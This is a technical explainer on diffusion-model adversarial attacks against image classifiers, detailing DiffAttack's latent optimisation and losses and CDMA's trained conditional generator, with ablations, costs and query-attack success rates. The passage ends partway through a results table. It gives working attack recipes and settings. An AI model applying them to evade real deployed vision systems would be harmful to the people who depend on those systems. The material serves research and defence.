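# Diffusion-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers: DiffAttack, CDMA and their successors, and their results against defended models

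## Adversarial examples and diffusion models: what the reader needs first

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The list has 1,000 labels for ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of this research. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2013, and for most of that time they created them by adding faint noise to the pixels.

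In 2023, Chen, Chen and colleagues at Beihang University instead edited the picture using a diffusion model, the type of network behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They hoped that a network trained to produce natural pictures would keep the altered picture natural too. They named the method DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* and believed it was the first of its kind. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogued eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers.

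### The pixel limit, and why some attackers drop it

The classic attack is an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the clean picture, $y$ its correct label and $J(x', y)$ the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to $y$. The attacker looks for the altered picture $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

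The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a typical setting, a value of 200 on the 0 to 255 scale can become anything between 184 and 216.

To solve the problem, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result ($\Pi$) back inside the limit:

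$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{x} J(x_k, y))\big).$$

A few rounds are usually enough, though there are many refinements. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition whose winners carried over part of each gradient to the next round and randomly transformed the picture along the way, so that the result would also fool classifiers they had not optimised against.

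The pixel limit is a poor proxy for whether a person will notice a change. In the DiffAttack comparison, Chen and colleagues found that pixel attacks left noise that viewers notice easily, even though the changes were within the limit. A change can also be far outside the limit and still be harmless. Rotating a photo of a bird by a few degrees changes a great many pixel values, but the photo still shows the same bird. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) used rotation to argue that a defence against small pixel changes may protect against nothing else. A real attacker also has no reason to respect the limit. An unrestricted attack therefore drops it and requires only that the picture look natural and keep its meaning.

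Once attacks are no longer held to a small limit on how much they change a picture, someone has to check that a picture of a bird still shows a bird. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which an attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed a bird, or unambiguously a bicycle. In the 2021 competition, five people compared each altered picture with its original, and the majority decided whether the meaning was unchanged. Human scoring changed the ranking. One team fooled the target models with 95.1% of its pictures in the first stage and 80.0% in the second, but finished fourth. Another team finished second with 46.1% and 76.0%. In their report on the competition, Chen and colleagues attribute that second place to the good visual quality of the team's pictures.

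### What the attacker knows

The victim model is the classifier the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute its gradients directly, as in the equations above. This is the easiest setting for the attacker, and good pixel attacks rarely fail in it. Chen and colleagues ran five of them against ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters. Each attack reduced the network's accuracy from 92.7% to zero.

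A transfer attack assumes much less, because the attacker never queries the victim model. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a classifier they fully control, and then applies it to the victim. The attack works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes, and often they do not. In those tests, MI-FGSM, a pixel attack with momentum, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, but Swin-B still classified 67.0% of the same adversarial images correctly. Swin-B is a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

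In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the victim model and uses its outputs to guide the attack. If the outputs include probabilities, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the probabilities change. If the model returns only a label, the attack is decision-based and has to rely on some kind of search. Both kinds of attack become less practical as they need more queries, because a real service can count and limit them.

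Results from these settings are not directly comparable. Transfer tables often include a column in which the surrogate and victim are the same network, and the results in that column are white-box rather than transfer results.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the formulation on which the attacks rest. They rescale pixel values from 0–255 to the range from −1 to 1 and then add Gaussian noise to the clean picture $x_0$ over 1,000 steps. The variance $\beta_t$ of the noise at step $t$ rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1 - \beta_s)$ up to step $t$, a single formula gives the noisy picture at any step without the steps in between:

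$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value. As $t$ grows, the first term fades and the second takes over. At step 1,000 the multiplier on the original picture is about 0.006, and practically nothing but noise remains.

Take one pixel with the value 200. Rescaled, it is 200/127.5 − 1 = 0.569. At step 250 this schedule gives $\bar\alpha_{250} = 0.524$, so the two multipliers are 0.724 and 0.690. Suppose the noise draw is −0.5. Then

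$$x_{250} = 0.724 \times 0.569 + 0.690 \times (-0.5) = 0.067,$$

or about 136 on the original scale. The pixel has become a good deal darker, and its neighbours, with other draws, have moved by other amounts.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training consists of picking a random picture, step and noise draw, and adjusting the network to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean picture, because the noising formula can be solved for $x_0$:

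$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

For the pixel above, the correct estimate of −0.5 recovers the value 200. An estimate of −0.4 would give 188.

The sampler of Ho and colleagues generates a picture by starting from pure noise and working back through all 1,000 steps. At each step, it removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. This process is slow, and the fresh noise makes the same starting point lead to different pictures.

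Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed both drawbacks without retraining the network. Their sampler, DDIM, estimates the clean picture and then mixes the same estimated noise back in at the lower level that belongs to an earlier step $s$:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\, \hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_s}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

This step is deterministic, and $s$ can be much smaller than $t - 1$. A 20-step sampler covers the 1,000 steps 50 at a time. It goes from step 250 to step 200, where $\bar\alpha_{200} = 0.659$. If the noise estimate is correct, the example pixel becomes 0.812 × 0.569 + 0.584 × (−0.5) = 0.170. This moves its value from 136 to about 149, closer to the original 200. Song and colleagues found that 20 to 100 such steps produced images comparable to those from 1,000.

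Using few steps makes it computationally practical for an attacker to pass a classifier's gradient back through the whole denoising chain. Because the starting point alone determines the final picture, the attacker can change the picture by changing the starting point.

### Finding the latent of a given photo

An attacker usually wants to alter a particular photo, and so needs its latent, the noised representation from which the sampler would regenerate that photo. DDIM inversion finds the latent by applying the DDIM step in reverse, from less noise to more. An exact reversal would need the network's noise estimate for the noisier picture, but that picture has not been computed yet. The method therefore uses the estimate for the current picture, which is close to the one it needs when the steps are small.

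Song and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of inversion by encoding and decoding the test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 × 32 photos. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps each way, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. An error of 0.014 corresponds to a typical shift of about 30 levels out of 255, so the short inversion alone moved pixels further than the 16/255 limit allows, before any attack. Diffusion attacks that start from inversion fit rather badly with such a limit and more naturally with the unrestricted setting.

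### Latent diffusion, prompts and guidance

Running a diffusion model on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the grid back into a picture. At a compression factor of 8, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few values in each cell. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise on the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion, the open-source generator that DiffAttack and several later attacks use, works this way. "Latent" can mean the compressed grid, a noised version of it, or, in models without an encoder, a noised picture. The compression also helps an attacker, because the grid leaves out fine detail that people barely see, so a change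 made there tends to show up more as a shift in texture or shape than as pixel noise.

The denoising network takes in a text prompt through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, and at several layers the network computes how strongly each position in the picture should draw on each vector. These weights form a map for every word, and the map for "dog" tends to be bright where the dog is. Self-attention computes similar weights between positions in the picture, and its maps follow the layout. Some attacks manipulate these maps directly.

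Guidance is a term added at each denoising step to push the picture towards a chosen condition. In its earliest form, classifier guidance, the term comes from a separate classifier that can read noisy pictures. For a condition $c$, such as a label, the sampler replaces the noise estimate by

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t),$$

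where $w$ sets the strength. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that this already resembles a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. A family of attacks takes the resemblance literally and steers towards a wrong label.

Ho and Salimans wanted guidance without a classifier. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one in a random share of cases, so that a single network learned to estimate noise both with the condition and without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

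$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

With $w = 0$ this is plain conditional sampling. Other papers, such as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the same rule with a scale $s = 1 + w$, so a "guidance scale of 1" means no extra guidance if it refers to $s$ but substantial extra guidance if it refers to $w$.

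Strong guidance also makes inversion less accurate. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the small errors of each inverted step add up and can make the reconstruction poor. One remedy, which DiffAttack includes, is null-text inversion. It inverts the photo without extra guidance, then tunes the vectors that represent the empty prompt until guided denoising leads back to the original photo.

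### Three families of defence

Adversarial training trains the classifier on adversarial examples, either alone or mixed with clean images. Input filtering and randomisation leave the classifier unchanged and instead blur, denoise, resize or pad the image before classification, to try to disrupt the attacker's finely tuned changes. Purification first passes the image through a separate network that tries to restore a clean version. Some of the best-known purifiers are diffusion models, because these are trained to remove noise.

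### Test images and measures

Most of the attacks are tested on the ImageNet-Compatible dataset, which contains 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. For DiffAttack, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 224 × 224 because Stable Diffusion could not handle the original size. Even without an attack, the eleven networks in the DiffAttack tests averaged 89.4% accuracy, ranging from 97.0% for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to 76.5% for Mixer-L/16, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

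| Measure | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | The victim's labels for the attacked images with the correct labels | Lower means a stronger attack |
| Attack success rate | The same labels, counting the mistakes | Higher means a stronger attack |
| FID | The whole set of attacked images with a reference set | Lower means closer to the reference |
| LPIPS | Each attacked image with its own original | Lower means more alike; identical images score 0 |

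Papers report either accuracy under attack, which a stronger attack lowers, or attack success rate, which it raises. A value of 30 is therefore a strong result for the attacker if it is accuracy and a weak one if it is success rate. Subtracting one measure from 100 reliably gives the other only if the classifier labelled every clean image correctly. The organisers of the 2021 competition chose their images to ensure this, but on the ImageNet-Compatible dataset, Mixer-L/16 mislabels 23.5% of the clean images. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have a success rate of 23.5% when counted over all images. If a real attack reduced the network's accuracy to 40%, the attack's success rate would be 60% over all images but about 48% over the images the network first got right, provided that none of the earlier mistakes turned into correct answers.

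FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, feeds both sets of images through an Inception network and summarises the internal features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

An FID value depends heavily on the reference set. Chen and colleagues compared the attacked images with the full ImageNet validation set, against which the untouched images score 57.8, so an attack with an FID of 62 has added about 4 points. The competition organisers used the clean originals as the reference, so untouched images would have scored 0. FID figures from papers with different reference sets are therefore not comparable. FID also compares only whole sets of images, so it cannot show whether a given image has kept its meaning.

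LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the perceptual distance between an original image and its altered version. It runs both through a network, averages the differences between their features over positions at each of several layers, and adds up the results. The 2021 competition used it to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures from the internet that the classifiers happened to get wrong. The organisers gave full marks for a distance of 0.2 or less and none for 0.7 or more.

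## DiffAttack: changing the latent of a pretrained image generator

Chen and colleagues treat an adversarial attack as a special kind of photo editing. Many editing methods for diffusion models invert a photo to its latent, change the text prompt and denoise again, so that the picture drifts towards the new description. DiffAttack keeps the inversion and the denoising but changes the latent instead of the prompt. A surrogate classifier supplies the gradient for the change, and the weights of the generator, Stable Diffusion, stay as they were. (Another attack from 2023, unrelated to this one and directed at purification defences, has the same name.)

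### From photo to latent and back

The attack works on one photo at a time.

1. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the 224 × 224 photo into a 28 × 28 grid with four values in each cell. The attacker then has 3,136 numbers to adjust, where a pixel attack has 150,528.
2. DDIM inversion takes this grid through 5 steps of a 20-step schedule, a quarter of the way from the clean picture to pure noise. The result is the latent $x_t$.
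3. Null-text inversion corrects the reconstruction, which would otherwise drift because the attack inverts with a guidance scale of 0 and denoises with a scale of 2.5. The prompt itself is just the name of the correct label. An attacker who does not know the correct label can use the surrogate's prediction.
4. The attack denoises $x_t$ over the five steps, decodes the result into a picture $x'$ and computes a loss. The gradient of the loss passes back through the decoder and the denoising steps to $x_t$, and an optimiser (AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.01) adjusts $x_t$. This cycle runs 30 times.
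5. The attack denoises and decodes the final latent, and the resulting picture is the adversarial example.

This procedure does not limit how much any single pixel can change. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the largest pixel change is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 13 times the 16/255 limit of the pixel attacks shown beside it. They still describe the altered picture as almost indistinguishable from the original. The two differ in broad patterns that follow the objects rather than in fine noise.

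The number of inverted steps strongly affects how the picture looks. Diffusion models determine the layout early in denoising, when the noise is still heavy, and add fine detail late. The attack inverts only the last five steps, so the layout stays mostly fixed. If it inverted fewer, the latent would already determine almost everything in the picture, leaving too little for the attack to change. Inverting more steps lets a small change to the latent grow over many denoising steps.

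Chen and colleagues measured this with Inception-v3, a convolutional network from 2015, as the surrogate, and with the other protections for the picture switched off. Inverting 10 of the 20 steps gave an FID of 97.9 and an LPIPS of 0.372, while inverting 5 gave 66.7 and 0.142. The untouched photos score an FID of 57.8, so the shorter inversion removed about 31 of the 40 points that the attack had added. The team saw similar damage when they inverted 5 steps of a 10-step schedule, which completely changed the structure of the picture. That setting also starts halfway to pure noise, so the noise level seems to matter more than the number of steps.

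### The three losses

The optimiser minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = 10\, L_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\, L_{\text{transfer}} + 100\, L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The classification loss, $L_{\text{attack}} = -J(x', y)$, has the same purpose as in a pixel attack. $J$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label $y$. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, $J$ rises from 0.11 to 4.6. The loss has a minus sign because the attacker wants a high $J$ but the attack minimises the loss.

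The attention loss, $L_{\text{transfer}}$, is the more unusual part of the method. It uses the cross-attention maps, which Stable Diffusion computes as

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where each row of $Q$ describes a position in the picture, each row of $K$ describes a word or part of a word in the prompt, and $d$ is the length of these rows. DiffAttack averages the maps for the label's name over all the denoising steps and takes the variance of the average map across its pixels.

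Suppose the average map has only four pixels and the object is in the first: (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.2025 for the bright pixel and 0.0225 for each of the others, so the variance is

$$\frac{0.2025 + 3 \times 0.0225}{4} = 0.0675.$$

A uniform map, with 0.25 everywhere, has a variance of 0. The gradient of the variance with respect to a pixel value $a_i$ is $\frac{2}{4}(a_i - 0.25)$, which is 0.225 for the bright pixel and −0.075 for the rest. Minimising the loss therefore dims the map over the object and brightens it elsewhere. Moving the bright spot into the background would not change the loss, since (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) has the same variance as the original map. The loss falls only as the map flattens, and a flat map does not show where the labelled object is.

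The structure loss holds the picture together by preserving the self-attention maps, which follow its layout. DiffAttack keeps an unmodified copy of the latent, denoises it as well, and compares the two sets of maps at every denoising step:

$$L_{\text{structure}} = \|S_t - S_t^{\text{fix}}\|_2^2.$$

If the weight between two patches of a dog's coat is 0.3 for the unmodified latent and 0.1 for the altered one, that pair adds 0.04 to the loss. With five inverted steps, the structure loss lowered the FID from 66.7 to 63.5, and null-text inversion lowered it further to 62.3. Both reductions are much smaller than the one from shortening the inversion.

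Preserving the structure of the original picture weakens the attack. With VGG-19, an older convolutional network, as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other networks to 38.2%. When Chen and colleagues removed the structure controls, accuracy fell to 25.5%, but the FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2 and the LPIPS from 0.150 to 0.279. They warn that uncontrolled changes can destroy most of what the original picture showed, in which case a wrong label would no longer demonstrate an error by the classifier.

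### Is the generator a second surrogate?

Chen and colleagues justify the attention loss by arguing that Stable Diffusion can itself recognise objects. It was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures, its attention maps locate objects well, and other researchers have used such generators to classify and segment pictures. On this view, a latent that flattens the attention map fools Stable Diffusion as well as the surrogate classifier. Adversarial examples built against several networks at once transfer better than those built against a single network. DiffAttack would get part of this benefit without loading a second classifier, and Chen and colleagues call it an "implicit" ensemble attack.

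In an ablation, the team removed parts of the method and measured how much weaker the attack became. All the versions in the table use Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and none of the attacked models has a defence.

| Version of the attack | Accuracy of the surrogate (%) | Average accuracy of ten other networks (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 | 90.2 | 57.8 |
| Pixels changed directly, no diffusion model | 0 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
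| Latent changed, no prompt, no attention loss | not reported | 70.0 | not reported |
| Latent changed, with prompt, no attention loss | 10.9 | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| Full DiffAttack | 13.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 |

The full method gains 9.1 points over the version that changes pixels directly. Changing the latent and passing it through the denoising steps accounts for 8.0 of those points, and the attention loss adds the other 1.1. The attention loss helped against seven of the ten networks, by at most 3.6 points, and slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate itself. We would expect this trade-off if the attack were being optimised against two targets, so the result is consistent with the claim of a second surrogate, though the effect is small.

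Guiding the generator with the label's name added 3.5 points, and Chen and colleagues think this is because the prompt directs the attack to the object. If so, the prompt also draws on the generator's ability to recognise things, and recognition would account for about half of the 9.1 points. Raising the guidance scale from 1.0 to 2.5 made the attack transfer much better with little loss of picture quality, so the team settled on 2.5.

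Adding a second surrogate classifier strengthened the attack more than the attention loss did, except when the second surrogate was CLIP. Chen and colleagues left out the attention loss and built adversarial examples against two classifiers at once. Adding ResNet-50 to VGG-19 reduced the average accuracy of the nine remaining networks from 40.1% to 27.1%. Across the four pairs they tried, using two classifiers lowered accuracy by 4.1 to 14.1 points more than the full single-surrogate attack did. CLIP is an OpenAI network that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and it can serve as a classifier when given a list of captions. Using it in place of the attention loss, alongside VGG-19, lowered the average only from 38.2% to 37.3%, a gain as small as that from the attention loss. Stable Diffusion may well act as a weak second surrogate, with the advantage that it is already in memory as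 the generator.

The ablation does not show why the latent and the denoising help so much, because the version without a diffusion model drops the encoder, latent, denoising and decoder all at once. Chen and colleagues argue that fine noise tends to exploit quirks of one surrogate, and that denoising removes this noise and leaves broader changes to texture and shape, which other networks also respond to. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the sizes of the changes in their pictures.

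A further experiment tested DiffAttack on 200 aerial photographs, chosen because they differ from most of Stable Diffusion's training pictures. DiffAttack did better than S²I-FGSM, a strong pixel attack that varies the picture's frequency content, with all four surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reduced the average accuracy of the other three networks to 62.2%, compared with 77.2% for S²I-FGSM. With ViT-B, a Vision Transformer, the margin was only about one point, and neither attack transferred well. The experiment is small, but it suggests that DiffAttack can work on subjects that are uncommon in the generator's training data.

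The 74.5% in the table also comes from a rather weak baseline, a plain pixel attack without momentum or the other usual refinements. In the 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues included MI-FGSM, the pixel attack with momentum. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it reduced the average to 60.6%, which beats DiffAttack's 65.4%, but its images were much noisier, with an FID of 80.5 against 62.3. Inception-v3 was also the worst of the nine surrogates for DiffAttack, and the other eight gave averages between 22.2% and 46.8%. The ablation is good evidence that a diffusion model improves on a basic pixel attack with a similar number of iterations, but it does not establish that the improvement would be as large with a better surrogate or against a better pixel attack.

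### Variants that failed

Chen and colleagues also published several variants that did not work. The table gives the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Variant | Accuracy of the surrogate (%) | Average accuracy of ten other networks (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack as published | 13.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 0.126 |
| Text embedding changed instead of the latent | 13.4 | 80.1 | 58.8 | 0.108 |
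| Background kept, hard mask | 18.3 | 73.3 | 59.3 | 0.065 |
| Background kept, soft mask | 18.4 | 76.5 | 58.8 | 0.064 |
| Steering towards the second most likely label | 9.1 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 0.132 |
| Steering towards the next four labels | 5.9 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 0.133 |

Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text embedding, the vectors that represent the prompt, which is an obvious approach for anyone who comes from photo editing. They tuned the reconstruction with the surrogate's most likely label for the photo, replaced that label in the prompt with the second most likely one, and then optimised the second label's vectors until the surrogate gave the picture that label. This fooled Inception-v3 as often as the normal attack did, but the other networks still classified 80.1% of the pictures correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that text controls the picture at too high a level to make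 the local changes that an attack needs. However, this variant also drops the attention loss and targets one particular wrong label, so the use of text may not explain all of the difference.

Targeting particular labels is enough to make the attack transfer less well to other networks. In another experiment, the team kept the latent attack but steered it towards the labels that the surrogate ranked just below the correct one, and rewarded attention maps that favoured those labels. They reasoned that a picture should be easiest to push into a neighbouring category. With four such labels, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, but the average accuracy of the other networks rose from 65.4% to 69.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the narrower search, because the attack has to reach one of a few labels that the surrogate ranked highly instead of any wrong label. Part of the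 text variant's failure may have the same cause.

The masks were an attempt to make the change harder to see. The map for the label's name already shows roughly where the object is, so the team enlarged it to the size of the photo and divided it by its highest value to obtain a mask $M$ between 0 and 1. A hard mask rounds each value to 0 or 1. The surrogate then classifies the combination

$$x' \times M + x \times (1 - M),$$

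which takes the object from the altered picture and the background from the original. At a background pixel where a soft mask has the value 0.1, for instance, only a tenth of the change remains. The masks halved the LPIPS and preserved details such as the lettering on a hot-air balloon, although hard masks tended to leave blocky artefacts. But the attack became much weaker. With a soft mask, the other networks averaged 76.5%, a worse result for the attacker than the plain pixel attack in the ablation.

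Chen and colleagues infer that classifiers also use the background to recognise a picture, so an attack that cannot change the background is less effective. A simpler explanation may account for part of the loss: the masked pictures differ less from their originals, and smaller changes usually transfer less well. A fair comparison would have let the masked attack change the object more strongly, until both versions had the same LPIPS. The team's released code, *DiffAttack* (2023), includes masking and a shorter inversion as options for photos that come out too distorted.

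DiffAttack also failed as a targeted transfer attack, which succeeds only if the victim model gives a specific wrong label chosen in advance, whereas any wrong label counts in the usual untargeted attack. Chen and colleagues removed the attention loss and used VGG-19 as the surrogate. At the default settings, the attack succeeded on 61.4% of the pictures against VGG-19 but on an average of only 0.1% against the other ten networks. Increasing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 raised these rates to 99.8% and 3.7% but badly damaged the pictures, with an FID of 147.2 and an LPIPS of 0.508.

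The six other attacks in that test did no better at transferring a chosen label, averaging between 0.0% and 0.6%. Targeted transfer is a hard problem for all of them, and moving the attack into a generator's latent did not solve it. Given DiffAttack's untargeted scores, an attacker can expect many other classifiers to mislabel the picture, but has almost no control over which wrong label they assign.

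### The cost of each picture

DiffAttack needs far more time and memory than a pixel attack. On a single RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card from 2020, one picture took 29.9 seconds and about 14 GB of memory, so the 1,000 pictures of the ImageNet-Compatible dataset would take a little over eight hours. The four pixel attacks in the same comparison took between 0.2 and 5.5 seconds per picture and used at most 412 MB. According to the DiffAttack code page, the attack needs a card with at least 16 GB.

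The attack takes this long because it repeatedly runs a large generator. Much of the memory goes to the gradient, because passing it back from the picture to the latent requires keeping track of the calculations in every denoising step. Inverting four steps instead of five therefore reduced memory use to about 12 GB and the time to about 23 seconds. Cutting the iterations from 30 to 20 reduced the time to about 20 seconds. Chen and colleagues caution that both savings weaken the attack, although they also make the change to the picture harder to see. Newer software reduced the time to about 24 seconds without weakening the attack, and an RTX 4090 brought it below 18 seconds. Storing some of the numbers at lower precision did not help, because the program still had to hold the generator's weights at full precision.

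Half a minute per picture is no great obstacle for a transfer attacker, who can prepare pictures in advance, but it is too slow for altering pictures as they arrive or for large-scale adversarial training. Attacks that train a generator once and then alter each new picture in a single pass avoid most of this time. One of them, BIA, took 0.01 seconds per picture in the same comparison, but its results were poorer. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, BIA left the other networks at an average accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 38.2% for DiffAttack, and its pictures had an FID of 200.3.

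## CDMA: training a diffusion model to turn clean images into adversarial ones

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the Conditional Diffusion Model Attack (CDMA) in *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models*. They use it as a decision-based query attack, in which the target classifier returns only a label. CDMA trains its own diffusion model on adversarial examples, and the trained model then generates new ones. It therefore does most of its computing before the attacker chooses an image, whereas DiffAttack spends about half a minute per image searching the latent space of an existing image generator.

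### Two neighbouring distributions

Liu and colleagues treat clean images and adversarial examples as coming from two neighbouring distributions. Fooling a classifier then becomes an image translation task, like colouring a grey photo. A network trained on enough pairs of clean and adversarial images should learn to turn any clean image into an adversarial one, so the attacker no longer has to optimise each image separately.

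CDMA relies on different classifiers sharing roughly the same adversarial distribution. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make the fullest argument for this in *DTA*, which presents a related method that replaces the diffusion model with a normalising flow, a network of reversible steps that turns random noise into data. They reason that classifiers trained on the same pictures approximate the same distribution and so tend to fail on the same inputs. They add that the generator needs the clean picture as a reference because the adversarial change is so faint that the picture's own textures would otherwise obscure it.

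Every transfer attack relies on classifiers sharing mistakes. CDMA also relies on these mistakes being regular enough for a network to learn them from examples, without using any classifier's gradient.

### Pairs, training and sampling

1. **Making the pairs.** The attacker trains a few local classifiers, which Liu and colleagues call shadow models and which serve as surrogates. They used VGG-13, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, all convolutional networks. The attacker runs white-box attacks on these models and stores each adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$ with its clean original $x$. In the journal version, which has the same title, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) name the two attacks as MI-FGSM and PGD, the standard method of repeated gradient steps with clipping.
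2. **Training the diffusion model.** The attacker adds noise to the adversarial example, not to the clean picture, and trains the network to estimate that noise. The network receives the clean picture as an extra input:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}}, t, x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial example with the noise of step $t$ added.

3. **Attacking.** For a new picture $x$, the attacker starts from pure noise and denoises it with $x$ as the condition. The result is $\hat{x}$, which the attacker clips to the pixel limit $\varepsilon$ and to the valid range from 0 to 1:

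$$x' = \text{clip}\big(\text{clip}(\hat{x},\, x - \varepsilon,\, x + \varepsilon),\, 0,\, 1\big).$$

The attacker sends $x'$ to the victim. If the label is still correct, the attacker draws fresh noise and tries again, up to 1,000 times.

If a pixel has the value 200 and the model produces 225, clipping reduces the output to 216 with a limit of 16/255 and to 208 with a limit of 8/255.

The diffusion model learns to fool classifiers only from the training pairs of clean and adversarial images, since its loss includes no classifier. During an attack, the attacker uses the victim model's outputs only to decide when to stop, so a failed attempt does not improve the next one.

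The random starting noise matters because a clean picture can have many adversarial versions. Suppose half of the training examples raise a certain pixel by 16 levels and the other half lower it by 16. A network that predicted the adversarial picture directly with a squared-error loss would learn the average change, which is 0, and its output would no longer be adversarial. A diffusion model can generate either version. Liu and colleagues chose squared error for the noise estimate because earlier work found that absolute error gives less varied samples.

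Training used 2,000 noise steps, but sampling needed far fewer. In a test against ResNet-50 with at most 10 queries per image, 10 sampling steps gave a success rate of about 80% to 90% with a cosine noise schedule and about 40% to 60% with a linear one. With more steps, the two schedules performed roughly equally well. Liu and colleagues chose the cosine schedule with 50 steps.

| | DiffAttack | CDMA |
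|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Stable Diffusion, unchanged | Trained on clean and adversarial pairs |
| Limit on each pixel | None | 8/255 or 16/255 |
| Use of the victim during the attack | None | One label per attempt |
| Work for each new picture | 30 rounds of gradient optimisation | One or more random draws, no gradients |

DiffAttack uses diffusion to keep the picture natural, whereas CDMA uses it to reproduce adversarial noise, which its model learns from pictures that already contain it. In CDMA, only the final clipping step guarantees that the change stays small. Its pictures should therefore look more like those of an ordinary pixel attack than like DiffAttack's.

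### Success rates and query counts

Liu and colleagues tested CDMA on 1,000 random test images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 pixels, 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes). They attacked VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, which are all convolutional classifiers and had no defence. Each range below covers all four classifiers.

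| Dataset and attack | Limit | Success rate (%) | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 16/255 | 99.5–99.7 | 1.63–5.31 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 16/255 | 98.7–99.6 | 4.28–6.86 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, untargeted | 16/255 | 99.6–99.8 | 3.75–7.27 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 8/255 | 94.1–96.7 | 9.38–16.66 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 8/255 | 90.7–94.8 | 16.17–20.20 | 1 |
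| Tiny-ImageNet, untargeted | 8/255 | 92.1–95.3 | 11.63–31.98 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 16/255 | 91.7–95.5 | 7.47–27.85 | 1 |
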